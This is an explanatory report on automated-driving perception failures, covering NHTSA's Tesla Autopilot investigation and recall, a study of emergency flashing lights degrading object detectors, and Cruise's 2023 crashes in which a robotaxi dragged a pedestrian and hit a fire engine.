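NHTSA closed its investigation EA22-002 on 25 April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It excluded 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road after losing grip, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer.

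The emergency-scene crashes are among the 211 crashes, which included 13 fatal crashes and 14 deaths. NHTSA did not analyse the emergency-scene crashes separately in its closing documents. For 109 of the frontal crashes, it could measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the times and the number of crashes. The distances below assume a constant 70 mph.

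| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 313 m or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 156 to 313 m |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 63 to 156 m |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | Under 63 m |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was in view for at least five seconds. But in the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

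NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive. It compared the system with other manufacturers' Level 2 products and called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that did so much of the driving. When a driver turned the wheel slightly to correct the car's position, Autosteer resisted and then switched off. The other systems NHTSA tested paused their steering and then resumed it. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much.

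In December 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V-838, covering 2,031,220 cars. Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and changed them through a software update, which added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic signals. According to Teslarati, the update could also suspend a driver from Autosteer for repeated inattention.

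### Supervision or perception

NHTSA began by investigating crashes at emergency scenes and ended with a finding about drivers. That focus was reasonable because a Level 2 system depends on a person to handle what it cannot, and Tesla's manual told owners that it might not brake for stationary vehicles. Other companies' cars had similar weaknesses, so these do not explain why NHTSA found Tesla unusual. The frontal crashes were also not limited to emergency vehicles. One car hit a lorry turning across a highway in Virginia, and another hit a child leaving a school bus in North Carolina. An attentive driver might have prevented both crashes, whereas a better detector for emergency vehicles would not have helped.

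Poor supervision explains why nobody corrected the car's error, but not why a car with a camera and radar kept driving towards a fire engine. NHTSA's closing analysis refers to circumstances "outside of Autopilot's object or event detection response capabilities" and gives obstacle detection and path planning as examples, but NHTSA did not specify which of these failed at the emergency scenes. The software could have missed the vehicles, detected them and dismissed them as roadside objects, or classified them correctly and still planned to continue. Each fault would need a different repair, and the recall's published remedy addressed none of them.

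The drivers' behaviour is another reason to want that explanation. Many had passed the car's attention checks and still did not react. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies how people use automated vehicles, told Fortune (2024) that drivers can keep their eyes on the road while thinking about something else, and that no monitoring technology can force them to pay attention. If she is right, stricter monitoring will prevent some of these crashes but not all.

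The published evidence supports the finding about supervision much better than the radar explanation, because NHTSA had video and vehicle data on what many of the drivers did. The radar explanation fits the Culver City crash and the manufacturers' warnings, but it remains an inference for the other 15 crashes. It may also be incomplete. NHTSA found crashes in which the driver reacted late or not at all with every version of Tesla's hardware, so a fault in one generation of radar is unlikely to explain all of them.

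### Inquiries after the recall

NHTSA opened a new inquiry, RQ24-009, on the day it closed the old one, to check whether the recall had worked. The agency had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) states that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that appeared to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why the company had left them out of the recall. The agency had asked a similar question about the emergency-light update three years earlier.

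PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that when NHTSA's testers covered the camera, they could not identify a difference between updated and older cars in how soon driver warnings began. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, almost 99 percent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers became more attentive. There was no public notice of RQ24-009's closure as of December 2026, so it appears to remain open.

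NHTSA has since looked more directly at perception in Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system. In March 2026 it upgraded an investigation into crashes in poor visibility to an engineering analysis. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA (2026) described further crashes in which the system "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". The agency did not publish this kind of finding about the fire engine crashes, though those involved different software and conditions.

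That analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA opened a separate investigation of 2.9 million vehicles in October 2025, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) used federal records to identify three more fatal crashes. NHTSA redacts these records before publishing them, which limits what outsiders can learn about the software's role.

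Tesla meanwhile put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so no driver can supervise them from behind a wheel. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency also began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

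## An experiment on flashing lights and object detectors

NHTSA's Tesla investigation did not establish whether emergency lights had made the parked vehicles harder for Autopilot to detect. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such lights could do this. The team, mostly from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, put a flashing light on a car's roof, filmed the car with cameras from driver-assistance products and ran the footage through standard object detectors. As the light flashed, the detectors' confidence scores for the car rose and fell, sometimes dropping low enough for a driving system to discard the detection.

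The 16 Tesla crashes with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles prompted the study. The team calls the effect PaniCar but called it EpileptiCar in an earlier version of the work.

### The recordings

The first recording came from the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, aimed at a white Honda Civic with red and blue lights on its roof. The lights stayed off for 15 seconds and then flashed for 15. The team ran four detectors on each frame (single image) of the video: YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. Researchers use all four widely, and anyone can download them. The versions in the study had been trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs.

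The team then made 60-second recordings with seven products. Two were Level 2 systems, one from Tesla and one from a company referred to in the paper as "manufacturer C". The other five were dashboard cameras from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing, with functions such as lane-departure or collision warnings. A Samsung phone provided an eighth set of images. In most of these recordings, the scores became less steady once the lights came on.

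The experiment ran open-source detectors on footage from seven commercial driver-assistance systems, although *PaniCar* describes it as an assessment of those systems. A low score on an image from a Tesla's camera therefore shows how one of the open-source detectors handled that image. Tesla's own software might have done better or worse.

### From flare to a missed detection

Bright light scatters inside a camera lens and leaves streaks and haze, known as flare, on the image. To see how flare changed the car's appearance, the team compared two frames from the Tesla camera. SSD scored the car 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. The red and blue light also changed the distribution of colours across the car.

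The team proposes that this change in colour lowers the detector's confidence. A detector learns to recognise cars from patterns in its training images, and flare makes a car look less like those patterns. The two frames are consistent with this explanation, but flare also reduces contrast and can hide part of a car's outline, and the experiment did not separate these effects.

Suppose a driving system discards every detection with a confidence score below 0.5. It keeps the car at 0.98 but discards it at 0.03. In the second case, the planner receives a list of objects that doesn't include the car, which is a missed detection. A threshold of 0.03 or lower would keep the car but would also let through many false alarms.

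The score of 0.03 is an extreme case. The team picked the first frame at random but does not say how it picked the second. In the full 30-second recording, which is more informative, YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN all scored the car above 0.9 while the lights were off and below 0.4 at times when the lights were flashing. At a threshold of 0.5, each would have failed to detect the car at some moments.

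The scores also fell in time with the lights. The team applied a Fourier transform, which finds regular rhythms in a signal, to the scores from one of the dashboard cameras. All four detectors' scores had a peak at about 1.3 hertz (cycles per second) when the lights were on, but not when they were off. A light sensor aimed at the flasher in a laboratory recorded a peak at the same frequency. Faster R-CNN's scores also had this peak in recordings of four other cars, which were white, silver, yellow and red.

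This match is the study's best evidence that the lights caused the drops in confidence. A camera fault or a change in the background might also lower confidence during a recording, but would be unlikely to do so 1.3 times a second.

### How often the car disappeared

The size of the effect depended heavily on the flasher. The team tested two flashers, each with seven patterns, and filmed every pattern for 30 seconds. With the red and blue flasher, Faster R-CNN's confidence score for the car was below 0.4 in about 20 percent of frames. With the blue flasher, the score was at least 0.9 in 90 percent of frames.

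Colour may not explain the difference. In a separate test, blue, yellow and red lights all made the scores fluctuate much more than they did with the lights off. The two flashers may have differed in brightness as well as pattern, and the study does not identify which feature mattered.

A loss of 20 percent of frames is serious, but it would not hide the parked vehicle continuously. If the low scores came in one block per flash, each gap would last about 0.15 seconds, during which a car travelling at 70 mph covers about 5 metres. The detector would find the parked vehicle again after each gap, roughly ten times in an eight-second approach. The approaching car would hit it only if the gaps were much longer or the rest of the system handled the interruptions badly.

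The team added three published trackers, OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack, to Faster R-CNN, but the confidence scores fluctuated as they had before. The trackers depended on the detector's output and did not make up for its losses. However, the test measured confidence scores, and a carmaker's tracker might be designed to keep a parked vehicle on its list for a fraction of a second without a new detection. Waymo's software does something similar when a truck blocks its view.

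Darkness made the effect worse. The team filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from five metres away every 15 minutes as daylight faded. Scores stayed high in sufficient daylight, and in the dark when the flasher was off. With the lights flashing, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in complete darkness. At a threshold of 0.5, the car would still have been detected in this set-up.

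The team filmed the Fiesta from 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 metres, and average scores were highest at 10 metres. At closer range the lights saturated the image, and further away they hid the car, which filled only 0.9 percent of the frame at 30 metres. In the worst frames at 3 and 30 metres, Faster R-CNN did not detect the car at all.

A car at 70 mph needs about 70 metres to stop with firm braking, so all five test distances are too short. The decline in detection between 10 and 30 metres suggests that it might be even worse at 70 metres, but the light reaching the camera also weakens with distance, and the team did not measure detection that far away.

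Camera settings also changed the effect. Slower shutter speeds, which let more light into each frame, made the scores less steady. Higher light sensitivity made them steadier, and the frame rate made no difference. A manufacturer might therefore be able to reduce the problem by adjusting its cameras, though settings that suit a flashing light could make other objects harder to detect at night.

### Caracetamol

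The team also developed a software repair called Caracetamol, a combination of "car" and "paracetamol". It processes each frame in four steps:

1. A neural network called a denoiser removes flare from the image.
2. A retrained copy of the car's object detector searches the cleaned image.
3. The original detector searches the original image, so that the system keeps everything it would have found anyway.
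4. The software combines the two sets of detections.

Retraining a detector requires many night images of emergency vehicles with their lights on, and the team could not find enough, so it made its own from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images. It selected about 27,500 night scenes by their average brightness and added artificial emergency lights to each in two ways. The simpler method used a short program to paint a red or blue glow at a random position. The other used a CycleGAN, a pair of neural networks that learn to convert one kind of image into another without needing matched examples. One network learned to add emergency lights, and the other learned to remove them and became the denoiser.

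The team tested the fix on real YouTube footage. For some of the work, they used older detectors, including YOLOv3 instead of YOLOv9. The table compares the original detectors with versions that used the denoiser and were trained on the painted lights.

| Detector | Average score, before and after | Scores above 0.5, before and after | Minimum score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50, 0.71 | 51%, 100% | 0.18, 0.59 |
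| Faster R-CNN | 0.63, 0.81 | 71%, 95% | 0.21, 0.45 |
| SSD | 0.49, 0.56 | 47%, 56% | 0.20, 0.23 |

At a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv3 missed about half of the detections before the repair and none after it. SSD improved much less, and the paper's summary of the gains omits it. The benefit also depends on the threshold. The share of YOLOv3's scores above 0.8 fell from 24 to 7 percent, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 would have missed more cars after the repair than before.

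Retraining accounted for nearly all of Faster R-CNN's improvement, raising its average to 0.80 without the denoiser. YOLOv3 needed both changes, because retraining alone raised its average only to 0.54 and the denoiser alone lowered it slightly.

A more serious gap is that the tests did not count false alarms, so they cannot show whether Caracetamol increases them. The team measured how confidently each detector identified cars, and a detector that had become more confident about everything would also score well. Such a detector could make a car brake for objects that are not there.

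The denoiser and one detector together took 20 to 37 milliseconds per frame, depending on the detector and the graphics processor. That is 27 to 50 frames per second, and the team wanted at least 30. But the complete design also runs the original detector on every frame, which these timings don't include. Adding it would require more time or computing power, and the team had no access to the processors that carmakers use.

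Existing flare-removal software performed worse. The team tried four methods, three of which needed at least 40 milliseconds per image before detection began. The processed images may look better to a person, but they did not make the cars easier for Faster R-CNN to recognise. Its average never exceeded 0.59 with these methods, compared with 0.63 on unprocessed footage.

### Other research on glare and emergency lights

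No independent team appears to have repeated the flasher experiment, but other researchers have found that flare can hide objects from detectors. *FlareX* (2025), which presents a dataset for training flare-removal software, shows images in which a detector finds bicycles and motorcycles only after the software has removed the flare. In another image, flare causes the detector to label bicycles as motorcycles. *LightsOut* (2025) reports that its method for improving flare removal also helps a newer detector, YOLOv11, in areas damaged by flare. These are selected examples of flare in general, so they support the mechanism but don't show how often it matters on the road.

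*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that detection was less stable at night than in fog or rain, and gives an example in which the detector found a nearby vehicle but missed pedestrians and buses. In the *PaniCar* experiment, the Fiesta's scores stayed high in the dark with the flasher off, so darkness alone does not explain the results. But that car was only five metres away, and on a real road darkness, distance and flare may occur together.

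Cameras that record short-wave infrared light might help. *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (2026) compared them with ordinary colour cameras. When glare hit the cameras near the end of a tunnel, detection from the colour images dropped sharply, while detection from the infrared images stayed fairly stable. The glare was steady, so the result may not apply to flashing lights.

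Emergency lights can also make a vehicle easier to find if the software is trained to detect them. In *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 2,112 images of European emergency vehicles with their blue lights on. It found 94.1 percent of the lights in the test images, and in field tests it detected them from up to 70 metres away. The system identifies the lights and their direction but not the outline of the vehicle, and it would need further training for red or amber lights.

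Tesla appears to have taken a similar approach with its emergency-light update of 2021. According to Electrek, the company changed its manual to say that Autopilot "detects and slows down for emergency vehicles' lights at night", but similar crashes continued. A driver dazzled by flashing lights can still work out that there is probably an emergency ahead and slow down. In a comment on the study quoted by The Autopian, David Doria, an engineering director at the car-parts supplier Magna, said that automated systems were still far from matching a human's ability to handle such situations.

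### Whether flare caused the Tesla crashes

On a web page about the earlier version of the study, Feldman and colleagues answer this question with "We do not know." "I do not claim that I know why Teslas crash into emergency vehicles," Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, said in a WIRED article that appears on Ben-Gurion University's website as *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*. One passage in *PaniCar* states that the risk "has already led to 16 documented accidents", but the experiment does not support that claim.

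Nassi told WIRED that he had suspected the lights from the start because ambulances, police cars and fire engines have different shapes and sizes. That makes the lights a plausible cause, but most of the struck vehicles were also stationary in or beside a traffic lane. Software that discounted stationary objects could have missed them with their lights on or off. Flare is an especially unlikely explanation for the Culver City crash, which happened in daylight, when the effect was weakest.

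The experiment also left out radar, which many of the Teslas carried and which flare does not affect. If flare hid a fire engine from the camera, the radar could still have detected it, so a crash would require a second failure. Tesla's design may explain that failure. Automatic emergency braking in the Culver City car required detections from both sensors, so a miss by the camera would be enough to prevent it from braking automatically. Flare could plausibly have contributed to a crash in this way, but no published log confirms it.

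No car in the study drove itself towards the flashing lights. *PaniCar* cites a warning by Shen and colleagues (2022) that errors in an AI component "do not necessarily lead to system-level effects" such as collisions. Detection can become unsteady on a moving vehicle, however. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a test vehicle whose detection confidence for an object dropped abruptly at 10 mph, even though the vehicle was getting closer and was already within the critical range for stopping. Whether such a drop causes a crash depends on how long it lasts and what the tracker and planner do in the meantime.

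In one of the 16 crashes, in February 2021, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot hit police vehicles at a traffic stop in Splendora, Texas. The driver was intoxicated. The Baker City Herald's *Exclusive video raises new concerns about Tesla’s self-driving system* (2023) summarises what the *Wall Street Journal* found in video and data it obtained from the car. Experts who watched the video thought the flashing lights had produced a hazy image, which the software probably did not recognise as a stopped vehicle. According to the log, the car recognised something in its path only 2.5 seconds and 37 yards (34 metres) before impact, while travelling at 54 mph.

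Those figures do not fit together well, because a car at a steady 54 mph covers 34 metres in 1.4 seconds, not 2.5. With firm braking, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it could have stopped if it had detected the vehicles 2.5 seconds away, but not if it had detected them 34 metres away. The log records the late detection but not its cause. The experts' view of the video is consistent with flare, but also with the software having discounted stationary objects.

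Many later Teslas do not have radar, so a camera failure could matter more in them. But the experiment cannot show whether they are vulnerable, because Tesla could have trained its detectors on flashing lights. Finding out would require a test of Tesla's own software or a log from a crash.

### Responses from Tesla and NHTSA

The team sent its findings to Tesla, NHTSA and the makers of the other products. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fell outside its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting security flaws. It did not say whether its cars were affected. Tesla treated the lights as an attack, but the study was mainly about ordinary emergency vehicles. Deliberate misuse is also possible in principle. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) found that pulsed light could degrade the image from a stationary driver-assistance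 camera.

NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". It did not name the systems or say that the lights had caused the problem. NHTSA (2024) did not mention flare in the summary that closed its Tesla investigation.

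## The Cruise crash of October 2023: a person under the car who was not recognised

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

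Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a Level 4 service, with nobody at the wheel. Less than two months before the October 2023 crash, another of its cars had collided with a fire engine.

Much more is public about this car's perception than about the Teslas'. Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on Cruise's data, and the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the two documents and disputed some of their conclusions.

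### From a tracked pedestrian to "occupied space"

| Seconds from impact | What happened | What the software registered | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The woman walked towards the junction | A pedestrian | Slowing for a red light |
| −7.9 | She stepped into the crosswalk ahead | A pedestrian, soon predicted to cross the car's lane | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She left the robotaxi's lane | A pedestrian | 13.5 mph |
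| −4.7 | She stopped in the Nissan's lane | A pedestrian | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph | A pedestrian, not expected to enter the car's path | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Nissan was carrying her | Tracking became intermittent | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed face down, 6.5 m ahead | Intermittent detections | 18.4 mph |
| −0.3 | She lay in the lane | Last correct classification as a pedestrian | About 19 mph |
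| −0.25 | The robotaxi began to brake and steer right | Occupied space ahead | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hit her | A collision on the side of the car | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stopped | No pedestrian | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moved off, dragging her | No pedestrian, though it briefly detected her legs | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good | A fault in the car's own movement | 0 |

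The perception system detected the woman with lidar, classified her correctly and tracked her for more than 35 seconds as she walked to the junction and crossed against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The car more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. She was, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Speeding up also left less time to react if something went wrong.

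The software's first error was not checking whether the Nissan might hit the woman. By 4.8 seconds before impact, the paths it predicted for the two were consistent with a collision, but it checked each path only for a conflict with the robotaxi's own route.

After the Nissan hit her, she spent about 1.7 seconds on its bonnet and roof, and the robotaxi tracked and classified her only intermittently during that time. The public documents don't explain why, but a person on the roof of a moving car has an unusual outline and no longer moves like someone walking, so new detections would have been hard to match to the old track.

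The car braked for an unidentified object filling the road ahead. Cruise's software sensibly treated such an object as a possible person, so the car could brake without classifying the pedestrian. It braked too late and slowed by no more than about 0.5 mph before impact.

Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before impact. She had only just landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had to respond instantly. Koopman concludes that the collision was physically avoidable, but Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

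The car had a better opportunity to avoid hitting the pedestrian when the Nissan struck her. If the software had braked in response to that collision, it could have taken two seconds to react and still stopped in time. But Exponent says the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the first. Its published stopping calculation does not support this, although the redacted pages may contain a reason.

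### Why the car moved off again

A robotaxi that stays in a traffic lane after a minor collision can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise therefore designed its cars to pull over after some collisions and remain still after others. The software selected a response based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed.

For this decision, the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. It therefore did not have to classify the woman as a pedestrian, and Exponent concluded that the lost classification did not contribute to the car's decision to move.

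The car moved because its software had the woman's position wrong. To locate an impact, the software checked the objects it had been tracking immediately beforehand. The lidars that supplied these tracks detected only her leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and recorded a side impact. The response to a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane, a milder response than an emergency stop.

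The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and should not have needed to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not treat the position as a place to stop.

| Input to the decision | What was true | What the software used |
|---|---|---|
| Object hit | A pedestrian | A vulnerable road user |
| Place of impact | Front of the car | Side of the car |
| Already in the outermost lane? | Yes | No |
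| Resulting action | Emergency stop | Pull over |

If the software had located the impact at the front of the car, the same rule would have kept the car still. A correct map would probably also have kept it still.

Pulling over is reasonable after a scrape with another car, but much riskier after hitting a person, because it is safe only if the person is clear of the wheels. Cruise's software treated the impact as one with a vulnerable road user but moved the car anyway, using a position based on one visible leg. Koopman calls this "a poor system-level safety approach". The rule, as described in the published documents, did not account for uncertainty about where the person was.

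Remote staff in Arizona had no chance to intervene, because the car started moving again about 0.05 seconds after it stopped. They connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was pulling over. Before a meeting with NHTSA the next day, a Cruise manager proposed explaining that remote staff had described the crash as a "minor collision" and that this made pulling over permissible. Their description cannot be why the car moved, because it was moving before they connected.

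The car stopped dragging the woman because its software was monitoring the car's own condition. Her body was resisting the car's movement, and the left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others. The software registered this as a degraded state 5.8 seconds after impact and began to stop the car, which took another three seconds. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) while looking for a place to pull over.

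### Recognising a person on the ground or under the car

A wide-angle camera on the left side of the car showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

A likely reason is the training data. Most driving images come from ordinary traffic, where nearly everyone is upright and many people are far enough away to be visible from head to foot. Images of someone lying under a car are bound to be rare unless a developer stages them with dummies. A detector trained mainly on upright people learns to detect a head above a torso above legs. Two shins beside a wheel match little of that pattern, so they may score below the detection threshold. Cruise has not published what its training images contained, so this explanation is an inference.

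The shape of the car also creates blind areas. Suppose a lidar sits 1.9 metres above the road and 2 metres behind the front bumper, and the front edge of the bonnet is 0.9 metres high. These dimensions are invented but plausible for a small car. The lidar's line of sight over the bonnet reaches the road 1.8 metres ahead of the bumper. An adult standing against the bumper is visible from the waist up, but a person lying flat, with a body 25 centimetres high, is completely hidden within about 1.3 metres of the bumper.

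At 18.6 mph, a car covers that distance in 0.16 seconds. The person is therefore hidden just before impact, which is when Cruise's software looked for the object the car had hit. Extra sensors mounted low on the car can reduce this blind area, but a person underneath may still be out of view.

A tracker can often distinguish a pedestrian from the background because the pedestrian moves separately from it. This clue is also lost when a person is trapped under the car and moves with it. Their legs then stay in nearly the same part of the side camera's image, as the car's own wheels do.

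Accounts differ on the woman's position at impact. According to Exponent, she was face down in the lane shortly before the bumper reached her. Notes from an internal Cruise interview record a remote operator saying that the crash flung her onto the robotaxi's bonnet, and Koopman accepts this account. Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operator to check it. If the operator was right, the car's view of her changed even more abruptly than in Exponent's account.

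Besides detecting people better, software can protect someone in this position by continuing to account for them after it loses track of them. Cruise's software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, and a camera had captured the Nissan hitting her. The software's tracks then broke up just before the car hit something low in the road. She was very likely to be close to the car or underneath it, even if no sensor could confirm this. If the software had kept her in its calculations, as Waymo's does with hidden vehicles, the car could have stayed still.

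Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it. He also suggests waiting briefly for remote staff. Such a rule would sometimes leave a robotaxi blocking traffic after a harmless bump. In this crash, the wait would have been a few seconds because the connection to remote staff opened so quickly, but they would still have needed a clear view of the pedestrian's legs to make the right decision.

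Exponent found no failed sensor and no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman classifies the problem as a functional insufficiency, a term from a safety standard for when a system works as designed but the design cannot handle a situation.

### The recall and the end of the service

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether the company should ground its fleet until it could improve the detection of pedestrians, including those under a car. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

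Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide on 26 October. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed a week later, covers all 950 driverless systems with the collision-detection software. It states that a car that has hit "a pedestrian positioned low on the ground" might pull over when it should stay still. The company estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

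That range is wide, and one crash does little to narrow it. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles in total. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance would be about 39 percent if they happened once every 10 million miles on average, and about 5 percent if they happened once every 100 million. Even the lower rate matters for a large fleet, because Cruise's estimate implies 2 to 20 such collisions over 200 million miles, a distance Waymo has now passed.

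Cruise responded by updating its collision-detection software. According to Cruise, a car with the update would have remained stationary in the October crash. The recall report does not say whether Cruise had corrected the way the software located an impact, made it more cautious about moving the car, or both. It also does not say that an updated car could recognise a person underneath it. Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and planned to add it to the driverless fleet before restarting that service.

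NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of Cruise, repeats the company's claim about the update but reports no independent test of it. NHTSA had examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused injuries. The summary does not say whether any of the other people hit were on the ground.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It said this was partly because Cruise had not disclosed, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving the agency a false record, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report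 To Influence A Federal Investigation*. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had stopped operating and none of its automated cars remained on public roads.

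## Recognising an approaching emergency vehicle

When a fire engine is on its way to an emergency, a self-driving car has to detect it, work out where it is going and get out of its way, often within seconds. This is a different problem from detecting a stationary one, like the fire engine in Culver City, which had stood across the carpool lane for 25 minutes when the Tesla hit it. Cruise's robotaxis had trouble with approaching emergency vehicles two months before one of them dragged a pedestrian in a crash.

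### The collision at Turk and Polk streets

Shortly after 10 p.m. on 17 August 2023, a Cruise robotaxi carrying one passenger entered the junction of Turk and Polk streets in San Francisco on a green light and collided with a fire engine. Police confirmed that the engine had its siren and lights on, including a steady forward-facing red light, according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023). An ambulance took the passenger to hospital with injuries that Cruise believed were not severe.

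Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023), published the next day, claims that the car recognised the siren as soon as it stood out from the background noise, and identified the fire engine almost immediately after it came into view. The car then detected the risk of a collision and braked, but too late. Cruise said this was because buildings at the corner hid the cross street until a vehicle was very close to the junction, and because the fire engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past the red light, which made its path harder to predict.

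The fire engine was in the oncoming lane, which probably also shortened the car's view of it. Photographs described in Fox Business' *Cruise robotaxi crashes into firetruck in San Francisco* show damage mainly to the robotaxi's right-hand doors, which suggests that the engine came from the right. Because Americans drive on the right, an engine coming from that side would normally be in the lane farther from the robotaxi. In the oncoming lane, it was closer to the robotaxi and to the corner that hid it.

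Cruise published no distances, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the robotaxi and the engine are both travelling at 25 mph and would reach the point where their paths cross at the same moment. The corner building stands 6 metres to the right of the robotaxi's path. The engine's normal lane is 10 metres from the front of that building, and the oncoming lane is 6 metres from it. If the engine keeps to its normal lane, it comes into view when the robotaxi is 16 metres from the crossing point. If it uses the oncoming lane, it comes into view at 12 metres. The robotaxi needs 9 metres to stop under firm braking, so it has about 0.6 seconds to start braking in the first case and 0.3 seconds in the second.

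A car could therefore recognise the engine at once and still hit it. But a siren can be heard round a corner, and Cruise did not say how long before the collision the car detected it or whether the car slowed down in response. It may not have, since InsideEVs' *Cruise robotaxis upgraded after fire truck collision* reports that Cruise later updated its cars to recognise more kinds of siren, slow down when they detect one and clear the way faster. In the example, a robotaxi that had slowed to 15 mph would have nearly a second to start braking for the engine in the oncoming lane, instead of 0.3 seconds.

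Cruise said its car perceived the fire engine correctly but had difficulty predicting its path in the time available. No published log confirms this, and Cruise later admitted giving the government a false report about its October crash. The company also said its cars had more than 168,000 "interactions" with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023. It did not define an interaction, so the number does not measure how often its cars had to give way.

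The day after the collision, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its active fleet immediately, until the agency finished its investigation and Cruise took "appropriate corrective actions", according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision*. *Cruise To Reduce Robotaxi Fleet By 50% In SF* (Dnistran, 2023) gives the daytime limit as 50 vehicles. The DMV, a state agency, said it had "requested" the cut, although Fortune's headline called it an order from San Francisco. The DMV also warned that it could suspend or revoke Cruise's permits, so the company had little room to refuse. Another Cruise car, with no passenger, had collided with a vehicle on the same night, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*.

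### Hearing a siren and finding its direction

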